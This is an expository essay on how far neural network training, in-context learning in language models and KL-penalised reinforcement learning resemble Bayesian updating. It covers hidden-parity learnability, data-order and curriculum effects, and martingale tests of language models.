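Nobody knows the exact posterior of a large network, so comparisons between SGD and samplers are uncertain. The analogy between training and Bayesian updating can also be tested without a sampler, because Bayesian updating has two properties that a step-by-step search may lack. Bayesian updating uses all the information in the data, however much computation that takes, and if the examples are exchangeable, it reaches the same posterior whatever order they arrive in.

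### A hidden parity

Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the subset has ten members, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. Any two candidates give different labels for exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones. Identifying the subset takes about 44 bits of evidence, and each label provides at most one. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is about one in a thousand. A Bayesian who began by assigning equal probability to every candidate would then predict new labels almost perfectly.

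In *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted*, Dmitry Vaintrob explains how to find the subset with linear algebra, without checking the candidates one by one. Let sᵢ be 1 if the i-th bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose 110 and 011 have the label "odd" and 111 has the label "even". Then s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0, so the subset consists of the first and third bits. For n bits, 2n random examples are almost always enough, and the computing time grows no faster than the cube of n.

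SGD has trouble because the labels affect its updates only through averages. If the labels are +1 and −1, the part of a weight's gradient that depends on them is the average, over a batch, of the label times some function of the input. Different parities are uncorrelated, so if that function stays between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all the candidate parities add up to at most one. An average over 1,000 examples has sampling noise of about 1/√1,000, so at most 1,000 candidates could shift it by more than the noise.

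At each step, a network with a million weights computes a million such averages and so tests at most a billion candidates. Covering all 1.7 × 10¹³ takes at least 17,000 steps, or 17 million examples, even if no two averages test the same candidate. The Bayesian needs 54 examples. If the subset can have any size, the network needs at least about 10²¹ steps, while the Bayesian needs about 110 examples.

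This is a rough version of a statistical-query lower bound. A statistical-query learner receives no individual examples, only averages of functions it chooses of the input and label, each accurate to within a fixed tolerance. The bound does not rule out learning small parities, because there are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits out of 100. Ordinary networks do learn such targets, often after a long plateau and a sudden drop in loss. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient can match the bound.

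Vaintrob says the impossibility applies to any architecture of reasonable size, but whether it does depends on how precisely the computer calculates gradients. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, proved that SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries when batches are large and gradients are coarsely rounded. If the rounding error is below 1/(8b) for batches of size b, SGD can imitate any efficient learner that works from examples, including one that does linear algebra. With batches of 1,000, that precision takes only 13 binary digits. However, the proof uses a network built for the purpose. Its derivatives reveal individual examples, and its other parts run the imitated algorithm. The proof is no reason to expect the same of a network that starts with ordinary random weights.

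### Solutions that a search can find

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent because knowing nine of the ten hidden bits gives no better predictions than knowing none. Vaintrob argues in the debate published by Lucius and colleagues that a network can learn a solution only if there is a "learning story" for it, meaning a path from a generic starting point on which each step is a small change that improves the predictions. In his view, whether SGD can find a solution matters even more than the solution's posterior probability.

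Vaintrob's later work with Kaarel Hänni, the other critic, supports this by holding the network fixed. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* presents their proof that, for certain scalings of the prior on the weights, a Bayesian neural network needs little data to learn any function that a small logic circuit computes. A reader asked whether this meant a network could learn the parity of 1,000 bits. Hänni's short answer was yes for Bayesian learning and no for gradient descent. The architecture and prior would allow the solution, so the obstacle in this case is the search.

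Developers can sometimes make a function learnable by gradient training if they add intermediate targets. Vaintrob describes networks that must output the parities of pairs of bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole string. With these extra targets, gradient training worked in experiments with up to 16 bits. The 16-bit network learned the parities of four and eight bits in its early layers and then combined them.

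Bushnaq, whose account Hänni and Vaintrob were criticising, agreed that it matters how easily a solution can be found, and called his own version a simplified first approximation. But he did not accept that local search is therefore a poor model of general intelligence. He argued that a mind that searches locally from moment to moment can still choose which problem to work on next, and that its rules for choosing can improve until they include formal logic. Vaintrob similarly says that a language model that has read enough mathematics might solve a parity puzzle by reasoning, even though training on parity examples would never have taught it the answer. He expects solutions reached this way to work, but to be less efficient than the ones the posterior favours.

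How often real tasks resemble parity is an open question. Vaintrob concedes that language modelling may not require solving such problems. He also thinks it reasonable to treat SGD and Bayesian learning alike when studying the neighbourhood of one solution or a simple component of a network. Partial learning greatly helps in predicting text, since a model that has learned only which words are common already beats uniform guessing. Parity is a counterexample to the general claim that training finds solutions with high posterior probability, but it is little evidence of how far training departs from Bayesian updating on text.

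### When one direction is harder than the other

Limited computing also makes the order of the parts within an example matter. In probability theory, x followed by y contains the same information as y followed by x. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of two prime numbers and their product. Predicting the product from the primes takes only multiplication, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. They prove that when a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse (a one-way function), an efficient model that fits the easy direction cannot also satisfy Bayes' theorem.

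They tested a milder case with chess games, training some transformers on the moves followed by the final position and others on the position followed by the moves. The second format was harder to predict. By their measure, it also led the models to learn more structure, although this difference vanished at low compute. An ideal Bayesian would have had the same total log loss on both formats.

### Averages that depend on the order

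The order of whole examples matters even in problems that need very little computation. Suppose a learner estimates an average by starting at 0.5 and moving halfway to each new observation. The data 0, 0, 1, 1 take the estimate to 0.25, 0.125, 0.56 and then 0.78. The same data in the order 1, 1, 0, 0 take it to 0.22, because the last observation has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If the learner instead moves 1/t of the way at step t, every observation has equal weight and both orders end at 0.5. Giving recent observations more weight is useful when the average drifts over time, but not when the source of the data is fixed.

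AdamW, the usual optimiser for pretraining language models, has the same form. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, explain that the model's weights are a moving average of past updates. Each step moves the weights towards a rescaled version of the latest update, covering a fraction of the distance equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Unlike the observations in the toy example, each update also depends on the current weights.

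To see which data a model retained, Bergsma and colleagues ran finished models over their own training batches in the original order. The resulting loss curve was lower for batches from some stages of training than from others, and for early batches the loss was similar to that on unseen text. The data were shuffled, so the curve would have been flat if the models had retained all batches equally. The researchers then trained ten copies of a model with 610 million parameters, placing the same five billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The copy that received this text where the curve was lowest predicted code best. They got the same result with three learning-rate schedules.

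A learning rate that falls during training reduces the bias towards recent data, much as the 1/t rule does. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that language models trained at a constant rate strongly overfitted the end of their training data, while models whose rate fell steadily to zero did not.

### Forgetting

Order can matter even when the data are consistent. Suppose the earlier model with two weights starts with both at zero and is trained to convergence on one observation at a time. Observation A requires that w₁ + w₂ = 2, and observation B requires that w₁ = 1. If A comes first, the weights move to (1, 1), which already satisfies B. If B comes first, they move to (1, 0), and training on A then adds a half to each, ending at (1.5, 0.5), which no longer satisfies B.

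A Bayesian who has learned B has no uncertainty left about w₁, so they attribute the whole remaining gap to w₂. Gradient descent doesn't track which weights the earlier data determined. Repeatedly alternating between A and B brings the weights to (1, 1), but pretraining rarely repeats text.

*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of forgetting by fine-tuning language models on pairs of mathematical skills, such as algebra and calculus. Mixing the two skills gave a combined accuracy 4.8 percentage points higher than training on one and then the other. About three quarters of that difference came from accuracy on the skill trained first. It was much less clear which skill should come first. The largest difference between the two orders was 6.2 points, but repeating the experiment gave differences of +1.0 and −1.5 points, which is a reason to distrust small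 order effects that nobody has replicated.

Order had a far larger effect when the data conflicted. Chen and colleagues split one set of problems at random and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. Training on the halves in turn, instead of mixing them, hardly changed how many problems the model solved, but it changed the share of correct answers written in one format by 27 points. The change was half a point when both halves used numerals. In their simplified theory, mixing produces a compromise, while the last block dominates when the blocks are separate. Stating the required format in each training input removed the effect. A Bayesian who treated the examples as exchangeable would have ended with the same share either way.

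A network can also retain information about the order of its training data, which a Bayesian posterior computed from exchangeable data would not. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six successive sets of facts about famous people under invented names. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After the model was trained for 30 more passes through all the facts in shuffled order, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

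### Curricula for language models

Developers can try to exploit order with a curriculum, a deliberate sequence of training data. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models on the same text samples, either in random order or sorted by one of three linguistic scores. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of "wh-" question by about nine points on average, but not for the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on superlative quantifiers by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage.

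The cause of these effects is uncertain, because sorting also changed when the models saw code, scientific abstracts and web pages. Elgaar and Amiri trained more than one copy of a model only at the two smallest sizes. The orders also differed less in training stability as the models grew, so the results may be weak evidence about the much larger models that companies deploy.

The learning rate may partly explain why curriculum studies disagree. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, point out that sorting text from worst to best saves the best text for when the steps are smallest. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested how data order and the learning rate interact in more than 250 runs. Its main model had already learned from 200 billion tokens of web text and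 then received another 21 billion tokens, including a fixed amount of mathematical text.

When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the rate was constant, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. An example's influence depends on the size of the steps when it arrives and on how much of its effect later training overwrites, and the balance between these differs under the two schedules. In all 19 comparisons, the best results came from keeping the rate high until well after the mathematics was introduced, then lowering it near the end.

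### Conclusions that do not depend on the route

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds still hold when training departs from Bayesian updating in these two ways. They apply regardless of how SGD found the network or what order the examples came in, provided that the examples were an independent sample before anyone sorted them.

The limits derived from Bayesian calculations also still apply to any learner. No method can reliably identify the hidden ten-bit subset from fewer than about 44 labels. The evidence that training tends to find simple functions is still valid too, but it comes from tasks where partly correct solutions already lowered SGD's loss.

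A trained network has not necessarily learned the solution the posterior favours. After 54 parity examples, almost all the posterior probability is on the right answer, but a network trained on them would still do no better than chance on new inputs. When the training data contain conflicting conventions, the one the model uses can depend on which came last in training, so knowing every example is not enough to predict it.

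## Learning from a prompt as Bayesian prediction

A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so we can't infer how the trained model learns in context from SGD's faults as a way of updating beliefs about the weights. A model with the lowest possible log loss would predict text like a Bayesian who is uncertain about what produced it.

### Why log loss rewards Bayesian forecasts

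Suppose a training set contains many sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence uses one coin, which lands heads 20% of the time in half of the sequences and 80% of the time in the other half. A sequence starts with two heads with probability ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.64 = 0.34, and with three heads with probability ½ × 0.008 + ½ × 0.512 = 0.26. So of the sequences that start with two heads, 0.26/0.34, or 76.5%, continue with a third.

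A Bayesian who knew how the training set was made would get the same figure by a different method. Two heads favour the second coin by 16 to 1, so the posterior predictive probability of heads is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 76.5%.

Log loss pushes a model towards this number. A forecast's avoidable loss is the KL divergence from the true distribution p to the forecast, so the best forecast is p itself. This holds for every context separately. If each sequence comes from a source θ, and sources occur with frequencies π(θ), then

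p(next | context) = Σ p(next | θ, context) × p(θ | context), summed over θ,

where p(θ | context) is proportional to π(θ) × p(context | θ). The right-hand side is the posterior predictive over sources. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove a version for tasks with inputs and labels, and point out that it does not depend on the architecture.

The prior in this argument is how often each source occurs in the training data. The argument doesn't involve a distribution over weights, and Agarwal and colleagues explicitly disclaim one.

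The argument describes the best possible forecasts, but it doesn't show that a given network can represent them or that SGD will find them. It also covers only contexts that occur in training. If no training sequence had more than 100 tosses, the forecast for the 101st would not affect the training loss.

### From hidden concepts to error bounds

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed the Bayesian account of in-context learning in 2021, in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They modelled documents as coming from a mixture of hidden Markov models. In each model, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and sets the probabilities of the visible symbols. A hidden "concept" determines which model generates each document, so predicting the document well requires inferring the concept. The examples in a prompt are evidence about that concept.

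*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) turns this idea into a theory of how large the errors should be. The theory assumes that each training prompt is generated by drawing a type of task, such as fitting a straight line, then a function of that type, then noisy examples of the function. Under squared error, the best forecast is the posterior mean, and any model's expected error is the posterior variance plus the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the error that remains even for the ideal Bayesian, and the Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the model's forecasts and the ideal ones.

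If a coin with a uniform prior lands heads in nine of ten tosses, the posterior variance of θ, the probability of heads, is 0.0107. A model that estimates θ as 0.9 instead of the posterior mean of 0.83 adds a Bayes gap of 0.0044. More pretraining can remove the Bayes gap, but reducing the posterior variance requires more tosses.

With N training prompts of p examples each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the Bayes gap is at most

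m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the network learns, d is the number of dimensions of one example and α measures how smoothly the ideal forecast depends on the examples. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data. Under further conditions, the ideal Bayesian's uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. After a few examples, the remaining error is therefore mostly that of learning the particular function.

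The theory also covers prompts whose inputs follow a different distribution from those in training, as long as the tasks and the noise stay the same. The Bayes gap then changes by at most a multiple of the distance between the two distributions of prompts. This bound therefore gives no guarantee for a task unlike any in training.

The theorems prove less about real language models than the word "provably" in the title suggests. The split into two parts holds for any bounded predictor, but the bound on the Bayes gap is for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, so that order cannot matter. The bound also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss. In experiments with an ordinary GPT-2 architecture, the gap shrank as N and p grew. A formula based on the theorem accounted for 91% of its variation, compared with 3% or less for formulas that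 used N or p alone.

### Small transformers against exact posteriors

Nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary text, so Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they could calculate it. They call these tasks Bayesian wind tunnels.

In one task, each sequence lists the inputs and outputs of a new random bijection on 20 symbols, a function that pairs each input with a different output. After five pairs, the correct forecast for a new input, the posterior predictive, gives probability 1/15 to each unused output and zero to the used ones. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such functions and the training set contained 100,000, so recalling earlier sequences could not help. On 2,000 new sequences, a transformer with 2.7 million parameters produced forecasts with an average KL divergence of 0.0008 nats from the posterior predictive.

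The other main task used hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Each sequence started with a description of a newly drawn model, and the network had to track the probabilities of the hidden states as symbols arrived. The divergence on this task was 0.0001 nats. The transformers were trained on 20 predictions per sequence but also did well on longer sequences, where a table indexed by the full sequence so far would have no entry.

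These results are far stronger than the rough agreement with Bayes' rule that researchers usually find when they test language models on coin tosses. The architecture also matters. Multilayer perceptrons of similar size, which cannot look back at earlier items, missed the posterior by orders of magnitude. In a separate recall test, networks read 16 pairs and then had to name the partner of a given item. The transformer was right every time, while an LSTM, an older design that compresses past inputs into a fixed-size memory, did no better than chance.

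A very simple procedure could also explain the bijection result. A program that rules out used outputs and spreads its probability evenly over the rest gives the exact posterior predictive without representing any bijections. A better test of inference would require the network to identify what kind of rule applies.

### Choosing between a rotation and an arbitrary rule

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) built such a test in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. It uses a hidden function on 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15. With probability one half, the function is a rotation, which adds a constant and wraps around after 15. Otherwise, it is chosen at random from all of the roughly 21 trillion bijections.

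Suppose the first pair is 3 → 8. One of the 16 rotations (add 5) fits, as does one sixteenth of all bijections, so the pair favours neither class. If the second pair is 10 → 15, that rotation had to produce it, while an arbitrary bijection could have sent 10 to any of the 15 unused outputs. The data now favour a rotation by 15 to 1. A third pair that also fits multiplies this ratio by 14, and a fourth by 13.

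| Pairs that fit one rotation | Bayes factor for the rotation class | Probability of a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 210 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 2,730 | 99.96% |

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, and it grows this fast because of MacKay's Occam factor. After three pairs, the entropy of a Bayesian's forecast is about 0.06 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for someone who assumed an arbitrary bijection. This difference would make it easy to detect a network that only ruled out outputs already used.

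A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came close to the ideal. The entropy of its forecasts was off by 0.12 bits on average, and larger models reduced the error to 0.005 bits. When a pair contradicted the rotation, the transformer's uncertainty jumped immediately, as it should.

Dalal and colleagues then shuffled the names of the symbols for each sequence and put a key to the new names at the start. A Bayesian's conclusions do not depend on what the symbols are called, but the network failed completely, with an error of 1.28 bits. A model with 316 million parameters did hardly better, at 1.17. When the names were arbitrary but the same in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits. A network that starts from random weights has no information about which token means 3 and which means 4, so fixed arbitrary names and ordinary numbers should be equally hard. The difference between their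 errors, 0.009 and 0.12 bits, is therefore probably due to the training runs rather than the task.

Renaming the symbols did no harm when the rule needed no arithmetic. For example, if a function swaps its symbols in pairs, then 3 → 9 implies 9 → 3, whatever the symbols are called.

| Rule to distinguish from an arbitrary bijection | Error with fixed names (bits) | Error with new names each time (bits) |
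|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiply by a constant | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swap symbols in pairs | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Multiply, then add | 1.11 | also failed (no figure given) |

The network could learn the parts of the renamed task. A model trained only to translate names into numbers with the key was right every time. A model that had to translate, add and translate back reached 18.6% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. As with the hidden parity, the objective rewards a solution that SGD does not find. We don't know whether SGD could find one with better training, especially for the task in the last row, where Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual curriculum that had sped up learning of rotations.

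So even when the problem is one of Bayesian inference and the training data are unlimited, training can produce either an excellent Bayesian forecaster or a model that uses little of the evidence. The log-loss argument applies equally to both, so it does not show which one will result.

### Large language models on the same task

Dalal and colleagues also gave the swapping task to five commercial models. The models' uncertainty fell as evidence accumulated, and their forecasts moved in the right direction. But GPT-4o's entropy was off by 0.60 bits, about 55 times the error of the small purpose-trained network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly smaller entropy error, 0.55 bits, but its forecasts implied a probability of a swapping rule that was off by 0.50 on average.

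The factor of 55 is rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable outputs of some models and had to estimate the forecasts of others from 20 samples. These models are also older than those now in wide use.

Another problem with the comparison is that the prompts told the models that the function was a bijection, but not that it had an even chance of swapping symbols in pairs. In one of the paper's examples, three pairs favour a swapping rule by about 17 to 1. That raises the probability of such a rule to 95% if the prior was 50%, but only to 15% if the prior was 1%. Part of the gap could therefore come from a reasonable difference in priors. Gupta and colleagues likewise attribute most of the errors in their coin-flip experiments to badly calibrated priors rather than faulty updates. But a prior should matter less as flips accumulate, so it would be a poor explanation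 for any overshooting that continued over the 100 flips in each of Samanta and colleagues' runs.

### Memorising the tasks or learning the distribution behind them

A model that learns from a finite training set could use more than one prior. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares two Bayesian forecasters with transformers trained on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns, each with its own mix of colours. The memorising forecaster's prior covers only the urns in the training set, while the generalising forecaster's prior covers every possible urn.

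Suppose the training set used only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and a prompt contains 60 heads and 40 tails from a new coin. The memorising forecaster favours the 80% coin by about a trillion to one (4²⁰) and predicts heads with probability 0.8. The generalising forecaster uses (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) and predicts 0.60. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the memorising forecaster's prior excludes the new coin's true bias.

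The transformers mostly behaved like one forecaster or the other. They memorised when there were few urns and generalised when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they generalised early in training and later switched to memorising, so a model can improve on its training tasks while getting worse at new ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe pretraining as a gradual shift of weight between the two forecasters. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

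γN^(1−α) × ΔL − C

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising forecaster's average loss is. C is its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data each forecaster needs. The generalising forecaster is simpler, so it has the advantage at first. The memorising forecaster fits the training sequences better, so that advantage shrinks and then reverses as N grows. With more urns, the memorising forecaster has more to store and its ΔL is smaller, so the reversal happens later.

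This is the same trade-off between fit and complexity that the learning coefficient describes. With three constants (α, γ and one inside C) fitted to some of the training conditions, the formula closely predicted the transformers' forecasts in those conditions and in others. In a version with linear regression tasks, it explained 97% of the variation. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of urns.

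Earlier researchers had called the generalising forecaster non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the urns in the training set. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether a learner is Bayesian depends on the assumptions it is judged under. Almost any learner would count as Bayesian if those assumptions could be chosen freely afterwards, but here the experimenters' choice of urns fixed both priors, so the Bayesian description is a substantive claim.

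The formula still departs from exact Bayesian updating as an account of pretraining. A Bayesian choosing between two fixed forecasters would count each training sequence in full, so the evidence would grow in proportion to N. The fitted formula discounts the evidence more and more as training goes on. The analysis also covers only two strategies, and it tests the formula on sequences from familiar urns but not from new ones.

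In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar formula to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how its answers to yes-or-no questions changed as they added examples to the prompt and altered its internal activations. The formula's predictions for settings left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Again the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, which is too slow for exact Bayesian updating if the examples are independent.

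### The martingale test

A different kind of test needs no assumption about the prior. Take a forecaster who regards a sequence of tosses as exchangeable, so that order carries no information. Its probability of heads on the next toss must equal its probability of heads on any later toss, given the same observations:

P(toss n + 1 is heads | first n tosses) = P(toss n + k is heads | first n tosses)

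Statisticians call this the martingale property. It implies that a forecaster who imagines further tosses, drawn from its own probabilities, should not change its forecast on average. After nine heads and one tail, the rule (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) gives a probability of 10/12 that the next toss is heads. Imagining a head, which has probability 10/12, moves the forecast to 11/13, and imagining a tail, which has probability 2/12, moves it to 10/13. The average forecast is 10/12 × 11/13 + 2/12 × 10/13 = 10/12.

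Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 coin tosses and let it generate more. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when they generated 100. Every model tested on numbers drawn from a bell curve clearly failed, except GPT-3.5. Both GPT models tested on descriptions of patients' symptoms also failed.

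Falck and colleagues rely mainly on short runs because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They also checked whether the models' uncertainty falls at the right rate as the number of observations grows, and found that it fell too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, and illustrate why this matters with a clinical trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, but the model's prediction for a patient can depend on whether it generates that patient's result first or last.

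Failing the martingale test is a defect when the data are known to be exchangeable. But every language model's forecasts are conditional probabilities under some distribution over sequences, so it does not follow that the models fail to condition on evidence at all, which Falck and colleagues suggest at one point. A failed test shows that position is informative under this distribution, which may be correct for text. For example, people who make up coin tosses alternate too often. In a made-up list, a tail is more likely right after a head than ten places later, so an ideal predictor of such lists would fail the test.

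For models that reason about a claim, *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a related test that avoids this problem. If a model is Bayesian, its initial confidence in the claim should not predict whether that confidence will rise or fall.

### The cost of incoherence

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability but ask how much this increases log loss. Suppose the Bayesian forecast for a coin toss is 0.5, and a model's forecast is 0.6 or 0.4 depending on the order of the examples. The average of the two forecasts equals the Bayesian forecast, while using either one alone adds 0.03 bits of expected loss per toss. In general, the expected excess loss from a random order is the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus the extra loss from not averaging.

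They measured the excess loss over the Bayesian forecast in two Qwen2.5 models after 256 observations, having mixed 1% of uniform guessing into the forecasts. On sequences of zeros and ones, it was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four symbols it was about twice as high. These amounts are small compared with the one bit of uncertainty in a fair toss, but larger than the Bayesian forecast's own loss from not knowing the exact bias, which is only about 0.003 bits after 256 tosses.

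After that many tosses, Bayesian and frequentist forecasts are also nearly the same, so short prompts are more informative. With only a few observations, the observed frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared, and the log loss is infinite when such a symbol first appears. Chlon and colleagues found that the models gave unseen symbols some probability and were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, most clearly when the prompt was short. They also treat adding one to every count as a frequentist alternative, but that rule is the posterior predictive under a uniform prior, so its forecasts are identical to Bayesian ones with that prior.

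In later martingale tests, the violations faded. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained on simulated data specifically to make Bayesian predictions. Their forecasts became slightly too narrow over the first few generated steps and then stabilised.

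The order of examples can still matter when the average loss is low. In the example with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4, someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds one half would act under one order but not the other, even though the evidence is the same.

### Looking for the posterior inside the network

The evidence so far concerns forecasts. It supports the behavioural claim very well for small networks on some artificial tasks, but only as an approximation for large language models. The process-level claim needs evidence about the steps between the prompt and the forecast.

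Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for such evidence in several families of language models. They recorded part of the last layer's activity at the final token of many prompts and found that it varied mainly along one direction, which tracked how uncertain the model was about the next token. The pattern was clearest when all the prompts came from one subject, such as mathematics. In another experiment, as they added labelled examples like "happy is positive" to a prompt, the activity moved along this direction and tracked the uncertainty a Bayesian would have had.

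This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The last layer has to determine the output probabilities, so it should contain some trace of their uncertainty however the network computed them. Uncertainty is also a single number, while a posterior has to represent which hypotheses are still plausible, so two very different posteriors can be equally uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues found further evidence for this by intervening on Pythia-410M, a small open model. Removing or disturbing the direction that tracks uncertainty destroyed the pattern in the activity, but the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not get correspondingly worse. They conclude that the direction is a readout of uncertainty, not a bottleneck through which the computation has to pass. The computation could be spread over many parts of the network, or it could use shortcuts that never represent a posterior.

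The small networks are better candidates for a claim about internal process, because their tasks have known hypotheses to look for. Dalal and colleagues suggest that a network could detect swapped pairs with a single attention head, a component that finds an earlier matching token and copies the one next to it. They did not look for such a head in the trained network, and they calculated the network's probability for each class of rule from its outputs, not its internal activity. A direct test would be to find where the network stores its support for a rotation, change that value, and check whether the next forecast shifts by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

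## Learning from reward and from one's own actions

Training text and prompts are data that someone else produced, but in training by reward, or reinforcement learning (RL), the data are the model's own outputs and their scores. The model's policy gives the probability of each possible action. For a language model, an action can be a whole reply, in which case the policy is the model's distribution over replies to a prompt. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty has the same form as a Bayesian posterior.

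### Rewards in the place of likelihoods

Call the starting model the reference policy, π₀, and let r(x) be the reward for output x. The penalised objective is to find the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where a larger β makes departures from the reference more expensive. The solution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange this definition to get r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z, and substitute that for the reward in the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

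β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification for variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution in a convenient family.

Suppose a model has three possible replies, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, we multiply the third probability by e², about 7.4, and rescaling gives 0.22, 0.13 and 0.65. This policy scores 0.41 on the penalised objective, while the unchanged model scores 0.20. Always giving the third reply also scores about 0.20, because the penalty subtracts 0.80 from the reward of 1.

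A detective would reach the same three numbers by starting with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three suspects and updating on a clue that was 7.4 times as probable if the third was guilty. The reference policy corresponds to the prior and exp(r/β) to the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that fine-tuning language models on human preferences should be understood this way. One advantage is that this view separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. In the example, one could reach the target without training by sampling from the reference model, keeping the third reply whenever it appears and keeping each of the others with probability e⁻², or 13.5%.

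### Conditioning on having acted well

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) extends the match to sequences of actions. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable to each step, meaning "this step was optimal", and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(r), where the reward r is never above zero. Given that every step was optimal, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If each action has only one possible outcome, this gives exactly the best policy under the penalised objective with β = 1 and a uniform reference.

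The match between maximizing reward and inference fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, while a gamble has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −5. The probability of "optimal" is 0.37 for the safe action and 0.50 for the gamble, so conditioning on optimality chooses the gamble 58% of the time. This happens because conditioning also changes the gamble's odds, since nearly all the gambles that count as optimal are ones that came out well. Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and adjusts only the policy, which reduces the gamble's probability to about 2%. The result is no longer the exact posterior, but the closest approximation to it that can be achieved with those probabilities fixed.

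### A goal is not an observation

A clue gives a detective information about who committed the crime, but a reward of 1 gives no information about any fact on which the three replies disagree, because the developer has decided which reply is wanted. Doubling all the rewards would raise the probability of the third reply from 65% to 93% without anyone learning anything. Running the update again with the new policy as the reference would have the same effect, whereas a detective who counted one clue twice would be making a mistake.

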